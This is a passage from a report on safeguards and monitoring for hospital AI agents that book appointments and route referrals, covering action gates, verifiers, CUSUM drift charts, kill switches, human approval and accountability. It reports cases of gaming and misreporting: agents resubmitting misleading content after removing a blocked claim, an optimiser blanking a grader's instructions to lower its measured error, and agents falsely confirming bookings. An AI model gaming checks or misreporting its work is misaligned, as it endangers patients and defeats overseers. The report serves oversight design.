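The reduction in serious errors from rules alone was small enough to be due to chance (95% confidence interval, from 6.1 points fewer to 0.5 more). Adding the checking model cut serious errors by a further 3.5 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. About two-thirds of all blocks were unnecessary. These blocks did not measurably reduce the share of tasks the agents completed, because the agents could revise and try again, but they would take up a lot of nurses' time if each one needed a nurse's review.

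The choice of agent mattered more than either safeguard. With only permissions in place, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 made serious errors in 7.3% of runs, compared with 27.1% for Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

With both safeguards in place, 17.4% of the runs with a misleading document still ended in a serious error. The agents had usually read the document, and 58% of the seriously wrong statements they wrote cited it as their source. A rule requiring a source for every claim, like ClinGuard's evidence gate, would accept such a statement. Replacing the small checking model with Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not reduce errors further, though the researchers tried this with only two of the agents.

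A checking model is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the agent. Suppose an agent is misled by a letter in 20% of cases. If the checker independently misses 20% of those errors, 4% of all cases get through, but if it shares the agent's misreading half the time, 10% get through. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in common, so buying the checker from a different company may help less than a hospital expects.

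Models are also weak at noticing what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes this problem in models that review AI-written clinical notes. Rules are well suited to finding such gaps because a program can consistently check every packet for a PASRR form. Rules can also compare dates, identities and appointment numbers exactly. A model is more useful for judging whether "possible embolism" in a report has become "embolism" in a summary.

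If a hospital uses both fixed rules and a language model to check actions, it must decide which prevails. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that a rejection by a fixed rule should override a model's approval, and never the reverse. Wahi had used language models to grade other AI systems, mostly ones that reviewed contracts, while an optimiser rewrote prompts to improve the scores. In one early prototype, the optimiser replaced the grader's instructions with a placeholder. This made the grader's output unusable, so the software filled in a middling score each time. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the change.

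Letting an agent revise and resubmit rejected actions carries a milder form of this risk, because the agent can learn what passes the check without doing the task. For example, if it is told that a PASRR form is missing, it could attach the wrong document under that label. In the Berlin study, 24% of runs with a justified block still ended in a serious error. In some of them, the agent had removed the claim that triggered the block and resubmitted the rest of the misleading content. More than half of the serious errors arose when the agent reported the task as complete, so Eminovic and colleagues recommend that a person confirm before a task closes.

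Gates on tool calls also leave the conversation unchecked. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into gates, excludes rules about what an agent may say. A gate can block a booking while the agent still tells the patient it is confirmed. Hong and colleagues describe a simple remedy, replacing the model's wording with a fixed message after certain actions. For bookings, the program would send that message only once the appointment is in the calendar.

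## Monitoring agents while they work

Checks before each action miss some errors, so hospitals also need to monitor what their agents have done. They need to catch individual errors soon enough to repair them. If an agent has just told a patient that an appointment is booked when it isn't, a program can find the error in seconds by looking at the calendar. Hospitals also need to notice when results get worse across many patients, for example when specialist clinics go from failing to acknowledge two referrals in every 100 to three or four. Each lost referral looks ordinary on its own, so the rise shows up only in the totals, weeks later.

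### Catching a false confirmation during the call

Hippocratic AI catches single errors with a verifier, a separate program or model that checks an agent's output or action against a source of truth. Its verifier combines fixed rules with language models. If the agent tells the woman with suspected bowel cancer that she is booked for Thursday, the verifier looks for that appointment in the scheduling system. If the appointment is missing, the agent can correct the mistake while she is still on the line. The verifier also checks that the appointments the agent proposes exist.

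In the company's audits, the verifier cut false confirmations from 490 to 130 per 100,000 scheduling interactions. Mukherjee and colleagues report that other models, which check again after the call, caught the remaining 130 within minutes, early enough for staff to phone the patients. Phoning corrects the error only if the patient answers and the agent has the right number.

The same paper gives overall error rates for appointment booking of 13.7% for the company's main language model alone and 0.1% for the full system. The verifier can't account for that entire drop, because the main model was measured without the more than thirty supporting models that normally assist it. The 0.49% figure, by contrast, apparently comes from the complete agent with only the verifier switched off. The booking error rate presumably also counts errors such as a wrong doctor or time, so it is surprising that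 the full system's 0.1% is lower than the 0.13% for false confirmations alone. The two figures may come from different samples, or the 0.1% may count only the errors left after later corrections.

The scheduling audits are hard to judge. Mukherjee and colleagues do not explain how the company chose the "thousands" of interactions or who decided that a confirmation was false. If there were 5,000 interactions, a rate of 0.13% would mean six or seven cases, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.06% and 0.28%. The company describes its audit of form-filling in more detail. Human reviewers re-checked every field in a random 2.5% of live calls and had to correct at least one field in about one call in 200. Such an audit can find errors that every automated check has missed.

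Random audits are good for measuring an error rate but rarely catch an error in time. With 10,000 calls a month, a 2.5% sample contains 250 calls. If 0.13% of calls end in a false confirmation, reviewers will find about one every three months.

Hospitals cannot rely on patients to notice mistakes either. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, a program that checked the agent's actions as well as its words rejected 54.2% of the calls that the simulated customer considered successful. Callers hear only what the agent tells them, so high satisfaction scores are weak evidence that the bookings are right. But the verifier would accept a real appointment at the wrong clinic.

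### Deadlines for steps that should happen

A lost referral, like an order in the VA's unknown queue, produces no event that could set off an alarm. ClinGuard's monitor therefore gives each expected step a deadline, so that a missed deadline can serve as that event. Wu and colleagues designed the monitor to track changes in each task's state, delivery receipts from the connectors that send messages, and EHR updates that ClinGuard did not cause. Those updates would show, for instance, that a clinic had cancelled the woman's colonoscopy after the agent finished booking it.

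Some signals concern a single case, such as an overdue task, a failed delivery or a missing acknowledgement. The monitor evaluates these signals and clusters of vetoes as they arrive, and they can stop an action already under way. For example, if a referral packet fails to reach the clinic, the system could hold back the message telling the patient that it has arrived.

The monitor computes some signals across many cases, using a rolling window of seven days by default. These signals include a widening gap between groups of patients, a change in the kinds of referral coming in, and a rise in alarms that staff override. The monitor can use them to restrict what the agent may do afterwards, but not to stop an action under way, because the pattern appears only after many actions are complete.

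The monitor also checks for tasks that repeatedly finish just before their deadline. Wu and colleagues do not explain why, but this pattern could mean that the agent is meeting deadlines without helping the patient.

### Detecting a slow decline

To find lasting changes across many cases, ClinGuard uses a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces the method to a 1954 paper on quality control by E. S. Page. The chart adds up small departures from normal until the total is too large to ignore:

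S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − baseline − slack)

Here x_t is this week's result, the baseline is the normal level, and the slack is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total, S_t, starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so a run of good weeks does not hide a later decline. The alarm goes off when S_t rises above a chosen threshold.

Suppose 2 in every 100 referrals normally go unacknowledged, the slack is 0.5 and the threshold is 4. If the rate rises to 3.5 per 100 and stays there, each week adds 3.5 − 2 − 0.5 = 1 to the total, which starts at zero and passes the threshold in week five, setting off the alarm. A rule that reacts only to weeks above 5 would miss this increase. A single bad week doesn't necessarily set off the alarm. One week at 6 raises the total from zero to 3.5, which is still below the threshold, and each normal week after that lowers it by 0.5.

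At 100 referrals a week, 17 or 18 patients' referrals would have gone unacknowledged by the time of the alarm, compared with ten at the normal rate. Restricting the agent at that point doesn't help those patients, so staff also have to search the past five weeks' records to find them.

Counts vary by chance, so the chart sometimes gives a false alarm. If the weekly number of unacknowledged referrals follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare events) with a mean of 2, this chart gives a false alarm about once every 47 weeks. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but also delays real alarms.

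Statisticians have also used such methods to look for human failures in medicine. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) mentions a related test that they applied retrospectively to deaths in two British scandals, one over children's heart surgery in Bristol and the other over murders by the family doctor Harold Shipman.

### What counts as normal

ClinGuard sets its baseline in shadow mode, where the agent runs on real cases and the system records its proposed actions without carrying them out. Staff still do the work at that stage, so the baseline for lost referrals reflects the existing process. At the Boston hospital that Erfani and colleagues studied, about 31% of referrals never got an appointment. An agent that did equally badly there would not set off an alarm, because the chart detects changes from the baseline and has no standard for acceptable performance.

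Normal performance also shifts when the software changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that drift can come from changes in the model, information retrieval, tools, refusal rules or users' requests. A new model can have a large effect. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of Hyperscribe, an agent that turns recorded visits into chart entries. The median score stayed at about 84% through three rounds of changes to prompts and data formats, while the version with newer language models scored about 95%.

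An update could just as well make an agent worse. Wu and colleagues therefore require a new baseline whenever the model, the rules or the pathway changes. But if an update doubles the rate of lost referrals and the hospital then measures a new baseline, the doubled rate will look normal on the chart. Hospitals can avoid this by comparing the new baseline with the old one before accepting it.

### Circuit breakers and kill switches

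ClinGuard assigns the agent a level of autonomy for each type of task in each unit. At level 0 the agent runs in shadow mode, at level 1 a person approves each action, and at level 2 the agent can carry out certain low-risk administrative actions alone. A circuit breaker lowers the level automatically if the monitor finds near-misses, long delays, unfair gaps between groups or an abnormal pattern of verdicts. The remaining work then goes to staff. A kill switch shuts down a whole pathway, such as all referrals to nursing facilities, while staff respond to an incident.

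In a bench test, the kill switch took 0.13 milliseconds to act, and a breaker triggered by vetoes took 0.47 milliseconds. Detecting a problem takes far longer, as in the CUSUM example, where it took five weeks. ClinGuard's triggers have not yet been tested in live operation.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* suggests triggers for pausing particular kinds of agent. An agent that sorts messages might pause if it sends an unusual share of them to an unusual destination, and an agent that requests prior authorization might pause if an insurer's approval rate moves far from normal. A trigger based on destinations could have exposed the VA's unknown queue in its first weeks if the monitor had counted every destination.

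The guide tells hospitals to decide beforehand who may pause and restart each agent, how staff will do its work while it is paused, and how often to test the pause switch. It recommends a practice run in which staff activate the switch and carry out the fallback plan. The practice run might show that part of the system keeps running after the switch is activated, or that the plan depends on a role with too few staff on nights and weekends.

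Switching off an agent can also remove a safeguard. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* gives the example of a model that blocks unsafe output or routes urgent cases, and advises hospitals to verify the fallback before releasing the system. If a clinic's agent is the only thing that detects red-flag symptoms in night-time calls, replacing it with a recorded message could do more harm than the fault that triggered the pause.

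### When nothing is ever rejected

A long run without rejections can also be a warning. ClinGuard tracks how varied the verdicts on an agent's proposals are, using a measure called consensus entropy:

H = −Σ p_v log p_v

Here p_v is the share of recent transactions that received verdict v. If 90% ended in "approve", 6% in "revise", 2% in "escalate" and 2% in "veto", H is 0.42 (using natural logarithms). If all transactions ended in "approve", H is 0.

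Wu and colleagues' alarm goes off when H moves well away from the unit's own baseline in either direction, or when the approval rate reaches 100% without a recent change in the rules, which may mean that the agent is gaming the checks. A low H alone does not set it off, because they expect H to be low once an agent knows a unit's procedures well.

H should be reported with the approval rate, because H doesn't show which verdict is most common. A unit where 90% of proposals ended in "veto", with the rest divided as before, would also have an H of 0.42.

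The checking model can drift, just as the agent can. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes having clinicians audit random cases and plotting their disagreements with the checking model on a CUSUM chart. If clinicians find more and more notes without follow-up instructions while the model's scores hold steady, staff should investigate. The cause may be a change in the checking model, the clinical system or the mix of patients.

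### Results by language and insurance

*TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing medical AI, warns that stable overall results can hide a decline in vulnerable groups. Suppose one patient in ten speaks Spanish, and a software update raises their unacknowledged referrals from 2 to 12 per 100 while the rate for everyone else stays at 2. The overall rate rises only to 3 per 100, and the chart described above takes nine weeks to signal a problem.

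ClinGuard's design therefore splits completion rates by language, insurance and site. A separate chart for Spanish speakers would react to this change almost at once, but it would also react to chance variation. With ten such referrals a week, a single unacknowledged one is a rate of 10 per 100, enough to take the total to 7.5. At the normal rate, this would happen every five or six weeks. The hospital would have to pool several weeks' results or raise the threshold, and either choice would slow detection for the Spanish speakers it wants to protect.

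The method has been tested on far more data than most clinics would have for a small patient group. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) found that CUSUM charts quickly detected lasting drops in performance in simulated batches of 1,000 cases each. Few clinics receive that many referrals from one minority language group in a year.

Splitting the results also multiplies the false alarms. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that this problem arises whenever many measures are monitored at once. A hospital that keeps a separate chart for every combination of five clinics, four languages and two types of insurance has 40 charts. If each gives a false alarm every 47 weeks, staff will receive nearly one a week.

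An agent's performance can depend as much on the kind of question as on the kind of patient, and an average over all questions can hide large differences. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, cites a voice system that completed 94% of its questions about daily activities but fewer than 10% of those about treatments.

Nobody yet knows whether ClinGuard's subgroup monitoring works. Wu and colleagues could not compare approval rates between groups because the sentinel approved none of the transactions in their study. Their planned trial will report results by language, insurance and site.

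### What hospitals monitor now

Many hospitals do much less than this. According to the same review of hospital AI, 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no way to detect drift continuously. Digital Health Insights reports that in an early 2026 survey of 387 senior healthcare leaders, 94% considered AI agents critical to their dealings with patients, but 40% had no real framework for measuring the agents' performance. The survey came from Hyro, which sells such agents and so has an interest in the 94% figure.

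Stanford Health Care monitors its AI systems using a framework set out by Keyes, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*. The framework covers whether each system is running properly, how well it performs and what effect it has, and it specifies what staff must do when monitoring finds a problem. *State of the AI* describes a team that has built radiology algorithms since 2019 and now has a monitoring plan for each one, though it began serious work on monitoring only in spring 2024.

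Duke's experience with Scout, a tool that searches patients' records, shows that usage, speed and cost are easy to measure at scale. Duke opened Scout to more than 8,000 clinicians' accounts on 9 July 2026 and logs every request, partly for safety monitoring. Before the launch, a security review found that the audit logs needed to be independently verifiable, so Duke sent copies to a separate logging system. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports in detail on 80,465 tasks, including how many people used Scout, how quickly it replied and what it cost. An earlier trial had tested Scout's accuracy, and the researchers did not measure it again or look at patients' outcomes.

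Hyperscribe's developers also collected comments from clinicians who used it in practice. The share of comments reporting an error fell from 79% to 30% over three months as the developers fixed problems. This is encouraging, but there were only 107 comments, and the share could have fallen without a drop in the error rate, because clinicians may have stopped reporting faults they had already mentioned.

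None of these three reports from live use follows an agent that books appointments or routes referrals. Research on other kinds of software offers little help. The 2026 review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* found only nine sources that had evaluated their methods in live use. Of its 50 sources on generative AI, 33 were websites for monitoring tools.

### What monitors miss

A hospital's monitor has access only to the hospital's own records. If the woman gives up waiting and has her colonoscopy elsewhere, the monitor counts her referral as lost even though she received care. If she goes to an emergency department in another city with a blocked bowel, the monitor may record nothing. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) identifies such divisions between organisations' data as a limit on monitoring and describes privacy, technical and organisational obstacles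 to removing them.

Harm can also appear too late to be a useful signal. If an agent's mistake delays a cancer diagnosis by two months, the case may look no different at diagnosis from any other cancer found late, and a hospital would need years of cases to see a change in the averages. *TRIAGE* recommends watching indirect signs in the meantime. For a scheduling agent, these might include how many patients a clinic redirects after their first visit, how many call again about the same referral, and how long it takes to get from an urgent referral to a colonoscopy.

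When an agent replaces staff, a hospital also loses the staff decisions it could have compared with the agent's. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that once radiologists stop reading a set of scans, a hospital can no longer audit where their readings differ from the AI's. The paper suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the scans that the AI called normal. A hospital could do the same with referrals by asking a coordinator to choose the clinic and urgency for a random sample, without seeing what the agent chose. Comparing the two sets of choices could reveal wrong-clinic bookings that a calendar check accepts.

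Hospitals that buy an agent have fewer ways to monitor it than its developer does. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), nearly all the more technical methods for estimating a model's reliability require access to its training data or internal workings, which vendors of commercial products seldom provide. Hospitals can still count unacknowledged referrals without that access.

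### Alarms that staff ignore

Alarms protect patients only if staff act on them. Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, warns that care teams may ignore high-risk alerts altogether when 80–90% of them are false. ClinGuard tracks how often staff override its alarms, how long they take to acknowledge them and how many escalations prove unnecessary. If overrides pass a set ceiling, the system tests a looser alarm threshold in shadow mode, and clinicians must review the results before the new setting takes effect. Without that review, a hospital could adopt a threshold that reduces alarms but misses more errors.

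*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* treats an override rate near zero as a possible sign that staff are approving the agent's actions without checking them. A hospital therefore has to investigate both very low and very high override rates, and it cannot tell from the rate alone whether the agent is right or the staff are tired.

A hospital can reduce the burden by limiting the number of alarms and deciding in advance how staff should respond to each one. *Learning Health Systems for Chronic Disease* recommends setting at least two or three triggers for an automatic review, such as worsening results in one group of patients, and making a standing committee responsible for the response. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations that assign each AI model to a team of a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist. It adds that most health systems do not yet have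 the staff or money to monitor their AI comprehensively.

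## Human approval, escalation and responsibility

Staff who respond to alarms often must also approve some of the agent's actions and take over cases it cannot handle. Their time is limited, so a hospital has to choose which actions need a person.

### Which actions need approval

ClinGuard has three autonomy levels. At level 0 the agent runs in shadow mode, at level 1 each action needs approval, and at level 2 the agent carries out low-risk administrative actions alone. Each grant of autonomy covers only one unit and one version of the rules, so an agent with level 2 for reminders in cardiology does not automatically have it in oncology.

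*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for kidney care. The agent can automatically run low-risk tasks, such as spotting missing tests or drafting documents. A clinician must confirm actions with moderate clinical consequences, such as recommending a specialist consultation. The clinician makes any decision that directly affects diagnosis or treatment, and the agent only supplies information.

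The table applies both schemes to ten actions. Wu and colleagues directly classify only two of them: sending a packet and choosing a destination. The other placements are interpretations of each scheme's criteria.

| Action | ClinGuard level | Kidney care scheme | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text directions to the clinic | 2 | Automatic | A mistake makes someone late |
| Remind a patient of a confirmed visit | 2 | Automatic | The calendar supplies the details |
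| Move a routine eye test by a day | 2 | Automatic | A delay does almost no harm |
| Offer a cancelled slot to the next patient on a list that staff ranked | 2 | Automatic | Staff have already set the priorities |
| Send a complete packet to a destination that staff chose | 2, if it passes every gate | Automatic | Nobody can unsend it, but code can check it first |
| Transfer a caller with chest pain to a nurse | 2 | Automatic | Waiting for approval adds delay |
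| Choose a clinic for a patient with unclear symptoms | 1 | Clinician confirms | The wrong clinic may cost weeks |
| Cancel an urgent colonoscopy at the patient's request | 1 | Clinician confirms | She may not know how urgent it is |
| Close a referral because the patient cannot be reached | 1 | Clinician confirms | No later event will reveal a mistake |
| Downgrade an urgent referral to routine | 1, with a clinician's signature | Clinician decides | This is a judgement about possible disease |

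A patient is entitled to cancel her own colonoscopy, so human approval in this case should mean that a nurse phones her before the clinic gives the slot away. She may be frightened of the procedure or have nobody to drive her home.

An agent should be able to hand a possible emergency to a nurse without approval, but it should need a clinician's agreement to lower a case's priority. A needless transfer takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, while a wrong downgrade can leave a patient waiting for months.

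Approval also does not make an action easier to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. A message telling a patient to stop her blood thinner is equally hard to take back whether an agent or a nurse approved it.

Some schemes would put much of this work in their lowest risk tier. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* places administrative and operational agents in the lowest of four tiers, on the assumption that their errors have little direct effect on patient safety. ClinGuard also rates specialty referrals as low risk by default, although a hospital can write triggers that move individual cases to a higher tier. Without such a trigger, a referral for suspected cancer would start in the same tier as one for a routine skin check. Clinicians and developers may be more cautious in practice.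 In the interviews reported in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), autonomy remained tightly limited even for administrative tasks, and one participant warned that unreviewed entries in permanent records would eventually lead to deaths.

### When approval fails

Approval protects a patient only if the reviewer would reject a wrong proposal. People often accept an automated suggestion and disregard evidence against it, a tendency known as automation bias.

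Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how 46 dermatology physicians used an AI system that cites its sources. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the system's answers and sources and could change their own answers. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first but the system was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source did.

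The difference may partly reflect the questions, since a wrong answer with a convincing source may also be more plausible in itself. But it is still a concern for systems such as ClinGuard that attach a source to every claim, because a coordinator who sees a genuine letter cited beside the wrong clinic may trust the booking more. Suppose a coordinator reviews 1,000 proposals and 20 are wrong. One or two errors would get through if she rejected them as often as the physicians who found no supporting source, compared with 13 at the other group's rate.

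The physicians also had an advantage that a coordinator would usually lack, because they had committed to an answer before they saw the system's.

An earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found an even larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A scheduling agent would probably err much less often than this simulated product, so its reviewers could be even less alert.

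Experience matters when a hospital decides who should approve bookings. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that more training protected strongly against automation bias, although the sample was small. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify. A junior clerk who approves clinic choices without access to the chart would have less experience and find the choices harder to verify.

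Human review can still remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition. Reviewers found omissions harder to spot than wrong statements, and in simulations clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Checking a booking can take longer. Duke's coordinators spend 10 to 15 minutes on a chart before choosing a cancer doctor, so reviewing 30 such bookings as carefully would take one person 5 to 7.5 hours. If a hospital allows only 20 seconds for each, it still requires approval, but the reviewer can't do most of the checking.

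Review can also come too late. Kelly asks whether anyone saw the decision to book the leg scan for the following week while they could still intervene. If a nurse reviews a batch of bookings on Friday, she is too late to prevent a patient's clot from reaching the lungs on Wednesday. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that oversight is most useful before actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences, and least useful as a final review that is only a formality.

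ClinGuard's published tests do not show how well human approval works. None of the test proposals required a signature, so the researchers never tested the part of the system that checks for one. Duke's planned trial will begin at level 0 and then move to level 1, with staff signing off on every action that reaches anyone outside the hospital.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists meaningless approvals as an unsolved problem for agents in general, but hospitals can at least measure them. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. For the riskiest bookings, a coordinator could likewise choose a clinic before seeing the agent's choice. A hospital could also add a few deliberately wrong proposals to the queue, block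 them from being carried out, and count how many the reviewers approve.

Warnings may help too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced how much of an AI system's bias people adopted, though the experiments used invented diseases. Explaining an AI's decisions is less dependable. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, it does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice.

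### When to hand over a call

An agent that hands over too few calls misses emergencies, and one that hands over too many keeps nurses from the patients who need them. Suppose a caller has probability p of needing urgent care, a needless transfer costs C, and a missed emergency does harm H. Transferring the call is better when:

p > C / (C + H)

If a missed emergency is 200 times as bad as a needless transfer, the agent should transfer a caller when the chance of an emergency is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. It would therefore transfer callers with a 1% chance of an emergency, although 99 of every 100 such transfers would be needless. A sensible policy can thus produce a high share of needless transfers. But a needless transfer does more harm when nurses are busy, because it delays someone else.

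Hippocratic AI reports that escalations fell from 3.40% to 0.77% of connected calls between June and August 2025, as the company moved to a new version of its system. Mukherjee and colleagues count a call as escalated if it needs an immediate transfer to a person or a review within 24 hours. Immediate transfers alone fell from 1.22% to 0.26%. For every 10,000 connected calls, staff would handle 77 cases instead of 340. At ten minutes each, that is about 13 hours of work instead of 57.

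The company attributes the fall in needless escalations to targeted follow-up questions from specialist models. These questions could plausibly reduce both needless escalations and missed emergencies. If a caller mentions chest pain, asking whether she has it now can distinguish an emergency from a follow-up visit about an episode in May. Raising the escalation threshold would also lower the escalation rate, but the system would miss more emergencies.

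The rate alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Mukherjee and colleagues also report that the error rate for escalation fell from 0.32% to 0.07%, and that none of the new version's errors caused harm. If these are shares of calls, errors fell from 32 to 7 in every 10,000. But patients would be worse off if the 32 were all needless transfers and the 7 were all missed emergencies, so a hospital needs to count the two kinds of error separately.

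It also needs to know whether the mix of calls changed. Hippocratic AI's agents handle calls ranging from insurance questions to follow-up after a hospital stay. If insurance calls made up a larger share in August, the escalation rate would have fallen even if the agent hadn't changed.

The most important missing figure is the number of patients who needed urgent help but whose calls the agent did not escalate. To find them, clinicians must review calls that were not escalated, and someone must check whether those patients soon went to an emergency department. A random sample is inefficient because such cases are rare. If 5 calls in 10,000 are missed emergencies, a sample of 1,000 calls would contain 0.5 on average. Reviewers could start with the few scheduling calls in which patients mention a symptom, and add a smaller random sample to look for symptoms the software failed to recognise.

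ClinGuard's load test shows the opposite problem. Of the 674 vetoed or escalated transactions, only 20.5% contained a violation serious enough for a hard block, and 5.0% contained one involving safety or money. Most of the rest involved medium-severity problems with the evidence for a claim. If all 674 went to the same nurse, the roughly 34 with a safety or financial block would be hard to find.

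### What a good handover contains

The person who takes over from the agent should not have to start again. If the woman with suspected bowel cancer mentions heavier bleeding while moving her appointment, the nurse first needs her name, a working phone number and her own words about the bleeding, and then needs to know about her urgent referral and blood thinner. The nurse also needs to know what the agent has already done, because if it cancelled the old appointment before recognising the symptoms, someone has to restore it.

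ClinGuard's log entry for each decision includes much of this information and lists any missing documents and signatures still needed. For serious interceptions, a shorter report gives what happened, why the system stopped the action and what a person should do next. A nurse on a live call needs something closer to the short report, with a link to the recording to check for speech recognition errors.

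Different cases also need to go to different people. ClinGuard sends administrative uncertainty to a navigator (a staff member who helps patients through the system) and high-risk clinical uncertainty to a qualified clinician. A missing insurance number can go to the navigator, but the woman's bleeding should go straight to the clinician.

The acceptable delay before human review depends on the case. Twenty-four hours may be fine for a question about diet before a colonoscopy, but it is far too slow for heavy bleeding. The agent should stay on the line until a nurse answers, because queuing a call does not mean anyone has taken responsibility for it. If nobody answers within a set time, the agent should try a second person and then direct the caller to emergency care.

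Hospitals and clinics need a separate plan for nights and weekends, because an agent can answer at any hour but nurses may leave at 5 p.m. If a nursing facility does not acknowledge a packet sent at 4 p.m. on a Friday, ClinGuard's four-hour alert reaches the case manager at 8 p.m. The hospital should either send the alert to someone on duty or decide that the case can safely wait until Monday. For patients who report symptoms, it needs a nurse on call or an agreement with an emergency line. It should test these phone numbers at night, because a wrong number does the most harm then.

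### Staff expect to remain responsible

For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026), Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. Participants were fairly willing to delegate scheduling, referrals and discharge coordination, but they expected to remain responsible for the results. One physician said, "I can't really say, ‘The AI did it, not me.’"

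The physicians tended to talk about accountability for a bad outcome, while the nurses talked more about having to notice and deal with the problem. One nurse pointed out that a patient harmed by the agent's mistake would come to the staff, even if the staff had not made the decision.

Participants also expected to spend less time booking and documenting, but more time monitoring the system and handling exceptions. One nurse worried about never being finished, because the agent would still be running after the shift ended. Mache and colleagues call this supervision a second-order workload, which a hospital will miss if it counts only the hours saved on the phone.

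The study's participants volunteered, and they mostly described what they expected from agents, not what they had experienced. The interviews therefore cannot show how much extra work agents create or whether staff would actually take the blame. But staff expected to answer for actions they might not have seen, a mismatch that hospitals would have to resolve. Participants asked for clear limits on what the agent may do alone, an explanation of its actions and a practical way to override it.

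### Who should answer for a booking nobody saw?

Kelly lists several parties who might be responsible for the delayed leg scan, including the physician who ordered it, the person who used to schedule such scans, the health system, the vendor and the team that configured the agent.

The argument for holding the clinician responsible is that patients need a professional who is accountable for their care. Thongprayoon and colleagues want clinicians to keep authority over high-risk decisions and to be able to stop or change an agent's action at any point. Holding the clinician responsible is reasonable for a decision she reviewed with enough time and information. It makes little sense for a booking that nobody saw, because a doctor cannot override an action she does not know about, and the doctor who marked the referral urgent may have done everything right.

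It makes the most sense to hold the vendor responsible for faults in the product, because the vendor knows the agent best and can correct a fault for every customer. Epic already takes a version of this position in its terms for outside developers. But the vendor may not control the hospital's triage rules or decide how many nurses are available to take transfers.

The provider (the hospital or clinic) decides which actions the agent can take without approval and benefits from the staff time saved. It also holds the referral and appointment records needed to find other patients affected by an error. The main objection to holding the provider responsible is that it may be unable to inspect the model or learn that the vendor has changed it. Before signing a contract, the provider can reduce this problem by demanding notice of changes and access to error data.

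These positions are still unsettled. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, reviewed 58 sources and found accountability and liability among the leading concerns, with responsibility spread across clinicians, institutions and developers. Only 12 of the sources dealt with agents in the strict sense. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* also concludes that existing frameworks do not make clear who is accountable when an AI-supported action contributes to harm.

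When a booking that no human saw goes wrong, the provider should answer to the patient first, whatever the law says about final liability. The provider chose to let the agent act alone, and the patient cannot be expected to work out which component failed. The provider can then seek compensation from the vendor if, for example, the agent confirmed an appointment that was never in the calendar. If the agent correctly followed the provider's faulty triage rule, the provider should bear the cost itself.

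ClinGuard requires every pathway to have a named owner. The owner needs the authority to reduce the agent's autonomy and enough working time to review its cases. Otherwise, the hospital will have made someone responsible for an agent they cannot control.

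## What clinical benchmarks measure that demonstrations do not

Anyone responsible for an agent needs to know how often it fails before letting it deal with patients. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, can give an estimate that a vendor's demonstration cannot. Four benchmarks released between April and July 2026 cover parts of referral, insurance, follow-up and booking work. On three of them, the best agent failed more than half of the tasks.

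### One chosen success

In a typical demonstration, a presenter plays a patient who wants to move an appointment. The agent offers two times, the presenter picks one, and the new booking appears on a screen. This shows that the agent can reach the calendar, speak clearly and reply fast enough for a phone call.

The presenter of a demonstration chooses the task and can rehearse it. If an agent succeeds in 28% of its attempts, a vendor who records ten independent attempts has a 96% chance (1 − 0.72^10) of having at least one success to show.

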